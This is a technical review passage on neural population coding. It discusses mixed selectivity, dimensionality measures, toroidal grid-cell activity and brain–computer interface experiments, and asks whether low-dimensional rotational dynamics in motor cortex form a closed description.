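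The extra neuron need not compute the product exactly. A neuron that fires at 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both +1 and is otherwise silent has the response

$$n = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + a + b + ab),$$

so the readout can recover $ab$ as $4n - 1 - a - b$. Researchers call responses like this nonlinear mixed selectivity. The geometry explains why they are useful. The four combinations of $a$ and $b$ sit at the corners of a flat square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. A neuron that responds to $ab$ adds a third axis, which raises one pair above the other, and a flat plane can then pass between them.

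Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this advantage in the prefrontal cortex. Two monkeys saw two objects in turn and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they were tested on recognising the sequence, and in others on recalling it. There were 24 conditions, given four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test. The researchers analysed 237 neurons, many of which responded to combinations, such as a particular object shown first in a recognition block.

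To check whether the combinations carried useful information, they added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for recognition and recall but preserved the differences between individual conditions. By the usual test, no neuron then distinguished the two tasks. A linear readout of the whole population still distinguished them, and its accuracy increased as the trial went on.

They then counted how many of the $2^{24}$ ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear readout could achieve. If it can achieve $N_c$ of them, the dimensionality of the activity is roughly

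$$d = \log_2 N_c.$$

The estimated dimensionality approached its maximum of 24 as the researchers included more neurons, while simulated neurons that each encoded one variable gave an estimate below 8. Part of the increase came from artificial neurons, which the researchers made by relabelling the objects in the recorded responses. Using these artificial neurons assumes that unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones.

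When the monkeys made errors in the recall task, the dimensionality dropped, although a readout could still identify both objects. The drop disappeared when Rigotti and colleagues removed the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses. They concluded that the monkeys had remembered the objects but lost the nonlinear mixtures they needed to act on them. Ebitz and Hayden are less sure, because a readout can also fail when responses are noisier, and some errors come from exploration, which increases noise. Rigotti and colleagues had checked that the variability of single neurons did not explain the drop, which answers much of this objection. But the link is still a correlation, because nobody lowered the dimensionality to see whether errors followed.

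Similar evidence comes from mice that had to combine two cues in an exclusive-or task to decide which way to turn. According to *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the correct combination on error trials. The difference was smaller in the visual cortex.

The drawback of high dimensionality is poor generalization. If a readout can divide 24 conditions in any way, what it learned about them doesn't help it classify a new one. If the activity instead lies in a few dimensions that correspond to the task's variables, a rule learned for one object can apply to another.

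### How many dimensions are there?

The Rigotti measure depends on a list of conditions. A more common one, the participation ratio, uses only the eigenvalues from PCA:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $N$ if it is spread equally over $N$ directions. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give $6^2/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2$. One direction has most of the variance, so the activity counts as two-dimensional even though it occupies three directions.

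The participation ratio can be low even when many low-variance directions together hold much of the variance. For example, one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1 give a ratio of about 4, although the hundred low-variance directions hold half the total variance. When researchers report that a population is low-dimensional, they often mean only that a few directions hold most of the variance.

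Recordings from animals doing laboratory tasks usually look low-dimensional in this sense. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) cites a three-dimensional description of neural activity that separates the targets when monkeys reach outwards from a centre. It presents such findings as evidence that the brain uses low-dimensional activity as a strategy.

Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli have suggested that neural activity varies in only a few ways when the task is simple, such as choosing left or right from one piece of evidence. Ebitz and Hayden accept this explanation for many motor tasks but point out that animals may use more variables than the experimenter built into the task. For example, mice making a simple choice between two images based their decisions partly on where the images were and on past rewards.

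Short recordings also make activity look low-dimensional. Cortical activity stays similar to itself for about 100 milliseconds and a reach lasts about a second, so each reach provides roughly ten independent states. Averaging over repeats of reaches in eight directions leaves about 80 independent states, so the analysis can't find many more than 80 dimensions, even in a recording of a million neurons.

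Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested how far such limits explain the data. They modelled a recurrent network with random connection strengths, added constant random inputs to represent the animal's situation, and calculated the participation ratio for a recording of limited length. The result was consistent with recordings from monkey motor cortex. At such lengths, the predicted dimensionality was low regardless of the values of many of the network's parameters, so a low participation ratio is not evidence of specially organised wiring. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead comparing the directions in which activity fluctuates across different behaviours, because these directions are more sensitive to how a network is connected.

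Experimenters found far more dimensions when they used richer stimuli and recorded far more neurons. Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed mice 2,800 natural images, twice each, while recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. They counted only variance that recurred when the same image reappeared. The variance of the $n$th component fell roughly as $1/n$, with no point beyond which the components were only noise. The decline was steeper for simpler sets of images, as Gao and Ganguli's argument implies.

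Manley and colleagues (2024) recorded up to a million neurons across the cortex of spontaneously behaving mice. Half of the variance lay in about 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The number of further dimensions they could reliably detect kept growing with the number of neurons, with no sign of levelling off. Most of these further dimensions had no obvious connection to what the animal was doing or sensing.

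These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. If eigenvalues follow $1/n$ exactly over 2,800 components, the first ten hold about a third of the variance, and the participation ratio is only about 44. With a million components, the same rule gives a ratio of about 126. The same activity can therefore look low-dimensional by one measure and practically unlimited by another. The small dimensions are reproducible, so they are not just noise, and an analysis that keeps only ten components cannot show what they do.

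Adding neurons to a network does not always increase the number of dimensions its activity occupies. *Layered Dissipative Neural Fields* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which the activity of a model with infinitely many neurons settles onto a surface with finitely many dimensions. Whether a real cortex meets such conditions is an empirical question.

### Rings and tori

PCA describes activity with flat spaces, such as lines and planes, but the states a population visits may form a curved surface. Bayones and colleagues use "neural manifold" only for a set of states with a reproducible shape, which may be curved, and call the flat space PCA returns a subspace. Many other writers use "manifold" for both.

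The difference can be large. Suppose 36 neurons together represent the direction of an animal's head, each firing only within its own 10-degree range. As the head turns full circle, the population passes through 36 states and returns to the first. These states form a ring, and one angle specifies the population's position on it. But each state lies along a different axis, so PCA finds 35 equally important dimensions. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show that two widespread families of neural codes produce shapes so curved that methods for finding flat structure miss them.

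The activity of real head-direction cells forms a ring. Recordings of a few dozen cells have been enough to reveal it. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports this ring in mice during deep sleep, when the head is still. This fits the earlier finding that the difference between two cells' preferred directions stays constant when the landmarks move.

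Grid cells, found in and around the entorhinal cortex, are a more elaborate case. Each cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. The cells belong to groups called modules, and within a module the patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. When the rat moves by one full period of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The module's state therefore depends only on where the rat is within one repeating tile. Opposite edges of the tile correspond to the same states, and joining them makes a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

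In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded enough cells at once to check this, with 66 to 189 grid cells in each of six modules from three rats. They reduced the activity to six principal components and then used a nonlinear method to draw it in three dimensions, which showed a doughnut-like cloud. Such drawings can distort the shape of the data, so they also counted holes. They placed a small ball around every data point and enlarged the balls until they merged. Real holes stay open longer in this process than gaps caused by missing data. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube, and a single enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this combination far more clearly than data with randomly shifted spike times.

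*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* explains that, for sensory variables, the tuning curves of single neurons determine the shape of the population's activity. In the visual cortex, for example, tuning to the tilt of a bar produces a ring because tilt is circular. By the same reasoning, any set of cells with matching grid patterns will trace out a torus as the rat explores a room, so the torus may add little to what single cells already showed. Gamal Elsayed and John Cunningham (2017) raised the general objection that structure in a population may be an expected by-product of simpler features, such as how smoothly each neuron's rate changes and how neurons are correlated. They proposed generating artificial data that share those features but are otherwise random, and accepting only structure that is stronger in the real recordings than in the artificial data.

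For grid cells, the most convincing reply comes from situations in which tuning to the room cannot explain the torus. Gardner and colleagues put rats on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the hexagonal patterns of individual cells, and still found the torus in the population. They also found it in five of the six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, with the cells in much the same relative positions on the torus as when the rats were awake. One of the exceptions was a module of only 72 cells, which may have been too few. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. The mice could move only forwards or backwards, but the activity remained two-dimensional, so the task did not determine the number of dimensions.

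A sleeping rat receives almost no information about its position, so the torus seen during sleep probably reflects something within the brain that limits which combinations of grid cells can be active together. The leading explanation is a continuous attractor network, in which connections among the cells push the activity back towards a fixed family of patterns whenever it strays. The recordings fit this idea but do not trace the connections. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that rhythmic activity also contributes. Shifting spikes by up to about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus, but larger shifts weakened it while leaving the hexagonal maps mostly intact, which is a further reason to think that the single-cell maps alone do not account for the torus.

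### Testing a manifold by asking an animal to leave it

If a manifold reflects a real limit on activity, an animal should find it hard to produce patterns outside it. *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction with a brain–computer interface, a device that turns recorded activity into cursor movements. The interface lets the experimenter set and change the rule connecting activity to behaviour.

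Two monkeys moved a cursor to targets using signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. Each morning, the experimenters summarised the activity as ten weighted combinations of the signals, using factor analysis, a relative of PCA that separates variation the signals share from variation private to each. They called the ten-dimensional space of these combinations the intrinsic manifold. If $z_t$ is the list of ten values at time $t$, the cursor's velocity was

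$$v_t = A\,v_{t-1} + B\,z_t + c,$$

where the matrix $B$ determines how each combination moves the cursor.

Once the monkey controlled the cursor well, the experimenters changed the rule in one of two ways. A within-manifold change altered how the ten combinations moved the cursor, so the monkey could succeed by using its usual patterns for different movements. An outside-manifold change altered how the individual signals fed into the combinations, so success required the signals to vary together in new ways. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a within-manifold change might reverse the effect of raising both, while an outside-manifold change might make the cursor depend on the difference between them, which hardly ever changes.

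Over a session of a few hours, the monkeys largely regained control after within-manifold changes (42 sessions) but learned little after outside-manifold changes (54 sessions). The difference held in both animals. When the experimenters restored the original rule, performance briefly dropped after within-manifold sessions but not after outside-manifold ones. The drop suggests that the monkeys had learned something they then had to undo.

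Sadtler and colleagues checked several other explanations. The two kinds of change made the cursor equally hard to control at first, moved the rule equally far from the original, and required similar shifts in the preferred directions of individual signals. Hand movements were almost absent in both. The experiment is stronger evidence than any measurement of variance in recorded activity, because the manifold predicted the result of an intervention.

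Sadtler and colleagues chose ten dimensions partly for convenience. Their estimates ranged from 4 to 16 on different days, and they declined to say what the true dimensionality of the motor cortex is. The experiment also could not show whether the limit on producing new patterns lies in the motor cortex's own wiring or in the signals that reach it from elsewhere. The limit is not permanent, because monkeys learned to produce patterns outside the original manifold when Oby and colleagues (2019) trained them over several days and introduced the new rule gradually.

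Within a single session, neural activity was more restricted than the ten-dimensional space suggested. Members of the same team reanalyzed the within-manifold sessions, comparing activity patterns before and after learning. The monkeys had kept nearly the same repertoire of patterns but used them for different movements, even though new patterns inside the manifold would have moved the cursor more effectively. A flat space fitted to the data includes many states that the population does not readily produce.

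### The population doctrine

Results like these have led some neuroscientists to propose a successor to the neuron doctrine. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, describe a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Ebitz and Hayden define the population doctrine more generally, as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. In their view, the number of neurons recorded does not distinguish the approach. A laboratory can record thousands of cells and still analyse them one by one, or it can combine cells recorded on different days into one state space.

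One can use every method in this section without accepting the population doctrine. *A Population Doctrine in Neuroscience Workshop*, held at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science in 2025, listed as an open question whether population measures only represent activity more compactly or give insights unavailable otherwise. Bayones and colleagues treat descriptions of single neurons and populations as complementary. *Neuroscience of Behavior* makes the stronger claim that manifolds emerge from connectivity and plasticity rather than from the tuning of individual neurons. That contrast is too sharp, since connections also produce the tuning.

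Mark Humphries (2021) separated two claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "manifold". The weak claim is that reducing the number of dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of large recordings, and the strong claim is that it reveals how circuits operate. Ebitz and Hayden make a related distinction between all the states a population could occupy and the states that some of its neurons occupied during one task. Low variance in a short reaching task supports only the weak claim, as Zhao and colleagues showed with random networks. The torus persisted in sleep and the monkeys had difficulty leaving the intrinsic manifold, which supports the strong claim for those circuits and over those periods.

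Even then, researchers have to decide which neurons make up the population. In The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population*, Humphries objects that they usually mean whichever neurons their equipment recorded together, from a few hundred with electrodes to a million with imaging. He would prefer to group neurons by how strongly they influence one another, but no established method does this, and the groups would change between waking and sleep. He concludes that the neural population is a convenient fiction. Gardner and colleagues found their torus only after selecting which cells to analyze together. Grid cells made up between 8% and 26% of the cells in each recording, and the researchers had to pick them out by their firing patterns, sort them into modules, and set aside the ones that also responded to head direction.

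## Whether low-dimensional dynamics in motor cortex form a closed description

Describing a neural population by a few summary variables leaves out most of its activity. This does no harm if the description is closed, meaning that the variables' future depends only on their present values and on any inputs the description states. Otherwise, the description will make wrong predictions however much variance it retains. The motor cortex is a good place to look for a closed description because neuroscientists have proposed a simple rule for how its activity changes during a reach and have tested the rule in several ways.

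### What closure requires

Suppose the activity $x$ of $N$ neurons follows the linear rule

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax,$$

where the matrix $A$ specifies how each neuron's activity affects the rate of change of every other's. An experimenter keeps a few summary variables $y = Px$, each a weighted sum of the firing rates. They change at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = PAx,$$

which still depends on the full state $x$. The experimenter can predict $y$ from $y$ alone only if some matrix $B$ satisfies

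$$PA = BP,$$

because then $PAx = BPx = By$.

$P$ discards a pattern of activity $z$ if $Pz = 0$. When $PA = BP$, any such pattern also satisfies $PAz = BPz = 0$, so $A$ maps discarded patterns to discarded patterns, and they never affect $y$. Conversely, if discarded patterns never affect $y$, two states with the same $y$ always have the same $dy/dt$, so a suitable $B$ exists.

Three neurons are enough to show how a description can fail this test while retaining nearly all the variance. Let

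$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_2 + c\,x_3, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = 0.$$

The first two neurons drive each other in a cycle. The third stays constant during each trial, at 0.1 on half the trials and −0.1 on the rest. The parameter $c$ sets how strongly the third neuron affects the first. If $c = 5$ and every trial starts at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the state in the plane of the first two neurons circles (0, 0.5) when $x_3$ is positive and (0, −0.5) when it is negative. After half a turn, the state is at (−1, 1) on the positive trials and (−1, −1) on the negative ones.

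The plane $(x_1, x_2)$ is closed only if $c = 0$. Otherwise, an experimenter who drops $x_3$ will see trials that begin at the same point and end far apart, with no way to predict where each will end, even though $x_3$ accounts for only about 0.7% of the total variance over full turns.

A closed plane does exist for every $c$, with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2 - c\,x_3$, whose rates of change depend only on each other. But finding it requires knowing $A$. Principal components come from the covariance of the activity, and activity along the directions of greatest variance need not determine its own future.

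Real populations also receive signals $u$ from outside. The rule then becomes $dx/dt = Ax + Du$, where $D$ describes how the signals affect each neuron, and a closed description takes the form

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = By + PDu.$$

This helps to separate three claims that discussions of the motor cortex often run together:

- Low dimensionality: a few directions hold most of the variance.
- Autonomy: outside input is negligible while the movement lasts.
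- Closure: the discarded activity does not affect the summary variables.

With $c = 5$, the three-neuron system is low-dimensional and autonomous, but its high-variance plane is not closed. A population that only relays a two-dimensional signal from elsewhere is low-dimensional but not autonomous, though its description can be closed if it includes the signal as an input.

Recording equipment misses some neural activity before any analysis begins. *Computation through neural population dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for the recorded neurons and explicitly leaves out hidden neurons that can influence them. This simplification is reasonable, but it assumes part of what a demonstration of closure would have to show.

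### Rotations during reaching

The older account of motor cortex, on which the population vector is based, treats each neuron's firing rate as a function of movement parameters such as direction and speed. One difficulty is that a neuron may fire most for one reach while the monkey prepares to move and for another during the movement. On average, a neuron's tuning during preparation is almost uncorrelated with its tuning during movement.

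Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* that the motor cortex behaves somewhat like a pendulum. Preparation sets the population's starting state, and the activity that drives the movement then unfolds from it by a fixed rule. On this account, a neuron's firing rate reflects the population's current state, and any tuning to the movement is incidental.

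They analysed nine data sets from four monkeys, which waited for a signal and then reached straight to a target or around obstacles. The recordings comprised 469 single neurons and another 364 signals from electrode arrays, and each data set covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach. Their method, called jPCA, works as follows:

1. Average each neuron's rate over repeats of each kind of reach. Take the 200 milliseconds that begin when preparatory activity gives way to movement activity.
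2. Reduce the population to its first six principal components, $x$.
3. Estimate $dx/dt$ from the differences between neighbouring time points, and find the matrix $M$ that best fits $dx/dt = Mx$ while being skew-symmetric, meaning that $M^{\mathsf T} = -M$.
4. Plot the activity in the plane where $M$ produces the fastest rotation.

Skew-symmetry forces $x^{\mathsf T}Mx$ to be zero, so the state always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the origin. It can circle the origin but can't approach it or move away. In a single plane the matrix has the form

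$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the state at $\omega$ radians per second. The three-neuron example with $c = 0$ is this system with $\omega = 1$.

The monkeys' neural activity rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, including reaches that curved in opposite directions. The preparatory state largely predicted the path the activity then took. The rotation lasted for 1 to 1.5 cycles. The main plane accounted for 28% of the variance on average, nearly as much as the second and third principal components combined (29%). Most data sets contained two or three rotating planes, which together accounted for 50 to 70% of the variance.

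A method built to find rotations might find them in any data, so Churchland and colleagues applied it to shuffled data, muscle recordings, and two sets of simulated neurons. One set followed hand velocity, and the other followed a mixture of hand position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. None of these showed strong and consistent rotations. The activity in motor cortex also did not rotate faster when the monkeys reached faster, although it should have if it followed hand velocity. In one monkey, the fitted rate was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones. The fast reaches produced wider rotations instead.

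To show how brief rotations could drive a movement that is not rhythmic, they modelled the activity of a shoulder muscle as the sum of two rotations with fixed frequencies, which were 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one data set. Only the size and starting phase of the rotations varied from reach to reach, yet the correlation between modelled and recorded muscle activity was at least 0.97 in every data set.

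The study by Churchland and colleagues is good evidence for an orderly pattern that tuning to the hand's movement does not explain, but it did not test closure. It compared the skew-symmetric matrix with the best unrestricted matrix for the same six components, and the skew-symmetric matrix did nearly as well. So whatever the six components linearly predict about their own future is mostly rotation. The comparison does not show how much they fail to predict, or whether a seventh component would help. Churchland and colleagues also left open whether the dynamics are autonomous, saying that they might involve loops through the spinal cord and other parts of the brain.

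### Other sources of rotation

Later researchers questioned how much one can infer from a rotation. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, found that jPCA could also produce rotations from simulated neurons that only represented movement, and that the original shuffle tests did not reveal this. They devised a stricter shuffle that preserved the neurons' covariance, and still concluded that a dynamical system explained the recordings better than movement representation alone. The reaching data also passed Elsayed and Cunningham's comparison with artificial data. The rotations are therefore probably more than a by-product of smooth, correlated firing rates, but many mechanisms could generate them.

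One possibility is a simple sequence. Lebedev and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, argued that the rotations reflect neurons reaching their peak rates one after another. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, found this pattern in several published data sets. They sorted the neurons by the time of their peak and saw activity pass down the sorted list as a travelling wave. They then simulated a wave by giving neuron $j$ the rate

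$$f_j(t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t - a - bj}{\sigma}\right)^2\right],$$

where $a$ sets the start of the wave, $b$ the delay between one neuron and the next, and $\sigma$ the width of each peak. The formula contains no influence of one neuron on another, but jPCA finds a clear rotation in it. If we plot an early neuron against a slightly later one, we can see why. The state moves out along the early neuron's axis, swings towards the later neuron's axis and returns along that. With $b = 0$, all the neurons peak together and the rotation disappears.

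Waves are consistent with the dynamical account, because a recurrent circuit can generate a sequence as well as a series of inputs can. But because of waves, we cannot tell from a rotation whether the circuit or its inputs generated the sequence. Kuzmina and colleagues note that researchers have also found rotations in a part of the human temporal lobe while people listened to speech, where the activity presumably depends a good deal on the incoming sound.

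Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, showed that feedback from the body could be enough to produce rotational dynamics. They trained an artificial network to control a model arm and bring it back when something pushed it. The network received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. Its activity rotated, and the top two planes held 60% of the variance. They also trained a version without recurrent connections, and its activity rotated too.

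Sani and Shanechi (2021), in *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, explain how rotations can arise in a network without recurrent connections. Such a network always gives the same output for the same input, so its activity can change over time only if the input changes. Here the input came from the arm, whose position and velocity trace a loop when plotted against each other, as a pendulum's do. The network and the arm together can therefore be an autonomous system, but the units' activity alone cannot.

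Kalidindi and colleagues also pooled 553 motor cortex neurons from monkeys responding to similar pushes. They found rotations in motor cortex activity and in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, muscles and joints. The best unrestricted linear rule for the six main components of motor cortex activity explained half of the variance in their rate of change, and the best pure rotation explained 41%. The unexplained half could come from noise, nonlinear effects, outside input or discarded activity, and the fit does not distinguish among them.

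Feedback from the moving limb can't fully explain motor cortex activity during reaching because, as Churchland and colleagues pointed out, the activity changes for about 150 milliseconds before the hand moves. But signals from other brain areas could arrive in that time.

The type of movement also matters. When Kalidindi and colleagues trained their networks to follow a steadily moving target, the rotations were much weaker, so they may come partly from using tasks in which the arm starts and ends at rest. Suresh and colleagues (2020) recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they grasped objects and did not find the dynamics seen in reaching. The activity looked more like that of the somatosensory cortex, which depends heavily on its inputs. A closed description of reaching, if one exists, may therefore not apply to the hand.

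### Input during the movement

The most direct evidence against autonomy comes from mice. Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) trained mice to reach out and grab food. Average cortical activity during normal reaches was low-dimensional, with six principal components accounting for at least 97% of its variance. But using light to silence the thalamus, a deep brain structure that sends signals to the cortex, altered cortical activity and disrupted the movement at any stage of the reach. Using light to stimulate the endings of thalamic fibres in the cortex also disrupted both the activity and the movement, and the effect depended on the rate of stimulation.

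In another experiment, Sauerbrei and colleagues used light to silence the motor cortex itself, which stopped the mice from starting to reach. If preparation has to set the starting state, then once the light went off the cortex should have returned to that state before producing the reach. Instead, it sometimes went straight into the reaching pattern and sometimes failed to produce it. They thought outside inputs probably explained the difference.

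Silencing the thalamus might merely deprive the cortex of background excitation, so it cannot show on its own whether thalamic input helps shape the pattern of cortical activity. Sauerbrei and colleagues recorded from both areas at once in three mice and found that changes in cortical activity depended on both the current state of the cortex and what the thalamus was doing. They concluded that the generator of the movement pattern is spread over several interacting regions. The result may not carry over fully to the monkeys' simpler reaches.

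Activity that an autonomous rule fits well may still depend on outside input. In *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024) modeled motor cortex as a network of 200 neurons controlling an arm. The network could reach the targets with inputs that arrived only before the movement or only during it. They then calculated which inputs would produce fast, accurate reaches with the least effort. When the network had enough time to prepare, the total squared strength of the inputs before the signal to move was about 1.3 times that of the inputs after it. By this measure, over 40% of the input still arrived after the signal, even though preparation helped.

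Experiments with people suggest that inputs matter for longer movements. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with two participants who had lost the use of their hands through spinal injuries. Both moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface by attempting to move a thumb or finger. The experimenters changed how far a given pattern of activity moved the cursor, which produced quick movements of 0.4 to 0.8 seconds on average and sustained ones of about 2 seconds.

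Both kinds of movement began from similar states in the motor cortex. The population's state changed rapidly at first, but its rate of change then dropped by about 92% and stayed close to the resting level while the cursor kept moving. Activity in the last 300 milliseconds before the cursor arrived still reflected the direction of the target, so the participants were still trying.

If one autonomous rule governed both kinds of movement, the same starting state should have produced the same path. Yin and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of the study by fitting a linear dynamical system to the recordings of each kind. Each model described its own kind of movement better than the other model did, and many differences appeared only after the movement had begun. An autonomous system could hold its activity steady by settling at a resting point, but something would still have to make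 it settle in one case and stop in the other. Yin and colleagues suggest outside input. The participants could see the cursor, but they received no sensations from a moving arm. The result applies most clearly to interface control, and the computer partly assisted the quick movements.

### Activity that runs only one way

There is evidence that motor cortex receives inputs, but those inputs may not be able to produce any arbitrary pattern of activity. Athalye, Khanna and colleagues studied monkeys that moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface, so they knew exactly which command each pattern of activity produced. Many patterns produced the same command, and the monkeys used different patterns for the same command in different movements. A single low-dimensional rule predicted how one pattern would follow another across these movements, as well as the part of the activity that would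 produce the next command.

Athalye, Khanna and colleagues built a model that combines such a rule with feedback about the movement. Because the rule generates part of the population's activity, the population needs less input to control the cursor. The dynamics can therefore be the same across movements and still depend on input.

Oby and colleagues (2025) tested whether monkeys could violate the dynamics. The activity often follows one path as a monkey moves the cursor from target A to target B and a different path on the way back. The experimenters linked the cursor to a view of the activity in which the two paths were clearly separate, so the monkey could watch its own neural path on the screen. They then challenged it to follow a natural path backwards. The reversed path would pass through familiar states, so failure could not simply mean that the monkey was unable to produce those states.

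The monkeys failed even though they could see what they had to do and received rewards for succeeding. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) describes departures from the natural sequences as nearly impossible, even after extended practice. Pecchia's *The one-way paths of neural population activity* reports that Byron Yu, one of the researchers, called the sequences obligatory over one to two hours. Orsborn's commentary on the experiment, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025), suggests that the dynamics may both reflect and limit how the brain computes.

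This experiment goes further than the Sadtler experiment, which showed that monkeys have trouble producing unfamiliar combinations of activity. Here, the monkeys also had trouble changing the order of familiar states. This experiment does not show whether days of training would help, though such training had allowed other monkeys to produce activity outside their original manifold.

### Why a constraint is not yet closure

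Even if activity can only run one way, its present state may not determine its future. In the three-neuron example, the first two neurons' activity turns anticlockwise whatever constant value $x_3$ takes, so an animal that could set $x_3$ before each trial could still never make the activity turn clockwise. But the plane of these two neurons is not closed, because the centre of the circle that the activity follows depends on $x_3$.

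Limited inputs can also make a path hard to reverse. Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, trained recurrent networks to move a cursor while receiving continuous feedback about its distance from the target. Seven or eight principal components accounted for most of the variance in the networks' activity, which showed rotations like those in monkeys. Gurnani and colleagues then changed the rule connecting activity to the cursor, as Sadtler and colleagues had done.

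When only the input connections could change, the networks closed a median of 90% of the gap to perfect performance after within-manifold changes and 40% after outside-manifold changes. When only the recurrent connections could change, the networks recovered almost completely from both. Monkeys do show a difference between the two kinds of change, which suggests that they adapt within a session by changing the inputs to the motor cortex and leaving most of its internal connections unchanged.

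Gurnani and colleagues next sent the feedback through a separate controller with either 4 or 12 outputs. Before the cursor rule changed, the main network's activity was about equally low-dimensional in both versions. Outside-manifold changes remained harder to learn with 4 outputs, but with 12 the networks learned both within-manifold and outside-manifold changes well. The difficulty therefore depended on how many ways the controller could steer the network, which could not be inferred from the number of dimensions in the original activity.

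In a network of this kind, moving against the natural flow requires strong and suitably directed input. A monkey might fail to reverse a path because it can't supply that input, even if inputs shape the activity throughout every normal movement. Gurnani and colleagues did not demonstrate that this happens in the brain, and their model leaves out sensory delays. But the model shows that an experimenter could observe the constraint even if motor cortex were not autonomous and no small set of its variables were closed.

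Better decoding also doesn't show that low-dimensional dynamics form a closed description. Researchers who build brain–computer interfaces usually assume that the useful activity lies in a flat, low-dimensional space, in which some directions correspond to movement variables. In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025) built a decoder called MINT on a different assumption. It compares the current activity with a library of paths that the population's activity has followed before, and it allows similar movements to have very different neural states. A better assumption should produce a better decoder, and they found that MINT outperformed flexible machine-learning methods in 37 of 42 comparisons.

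This supports the idea that activity keeps to familiar paths, and gives reason to doubt that a few flat dimensions capture everything useful. However, a decoder only has to infer movement from the activity. It doesn't have to predict the activity itself, as a closed description must. In the three-neuron example, a decoder that needed only the current value of $x_1$ would work perfectly without $x_3$, but it could not predict the value of $x_1$ half a turn later.

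### How to measure closure

Researchers can sometimes derive a closed description of a trained network from its equations, because they know its weights, but in the cortex they have to test for one by prediction. Kao, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2015) took a step toward this in *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* by testing whether a fitted rule could help estimate the population's state on noisy single trials. The rules they fitted were consistent across days but included substantial decay. Under such a rule alone, the activity would die away, so other influences must help sustain it. These could be outside inputs, activity the model leaves out, or effects that a linear rule cannot represent.

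To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the summary variables $y$ and fit the best rule, linear or not, that predicts their next values from their present ones. Score it on trials and kinds of movement that played no part in the fitting.
2. Add the discarded dimensions of the same population as predictors. If the predictions improve, the original variables may not be closed.
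3. Add recordings from the thalamus and other connected areas. If these improve the predictions further, the population is probably not autonomous, though the description may still be closed once it includes these inputs.
4. Repeat the comparisons after perturbing the activity.

Sauerbrei and colleagues' paired recordings are a version of step 3, and their result counts against autonomy in the mouse. Step 2 is harder to interpret because of noise. Experimenters estimate $y$ from a limited sample of neurons, so additional neurons may improve the predictions only by making the estimate of $y$ more accurate. Experimenters could control for this by checking whether the discarded dimensions still improve the predictions when they estimate $y$ from a much larger sample.

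The opposite error, taking the plane to be closed when it is not, is also possible, and only a perturbation can expose it. If the three-neuron example is changed so that $dx_3/dt = 0.1\,x_1$ and $x_3$ always starts at a tenth of $x_2$, then $x_3$ remains a tenth of $x_2$ throughout every normal trial and never varies independently of the plane. With $c = 5$, the first equation becomes $dx_1/dt = -0.5\,x_2$. The current values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ then predict their future values perfectly, and adding $x_3$ would not improve the predictions. But if the experimenter pushes $x_3$ away from a tenth of $x_2$, the other two neurons will leave their predicted path.

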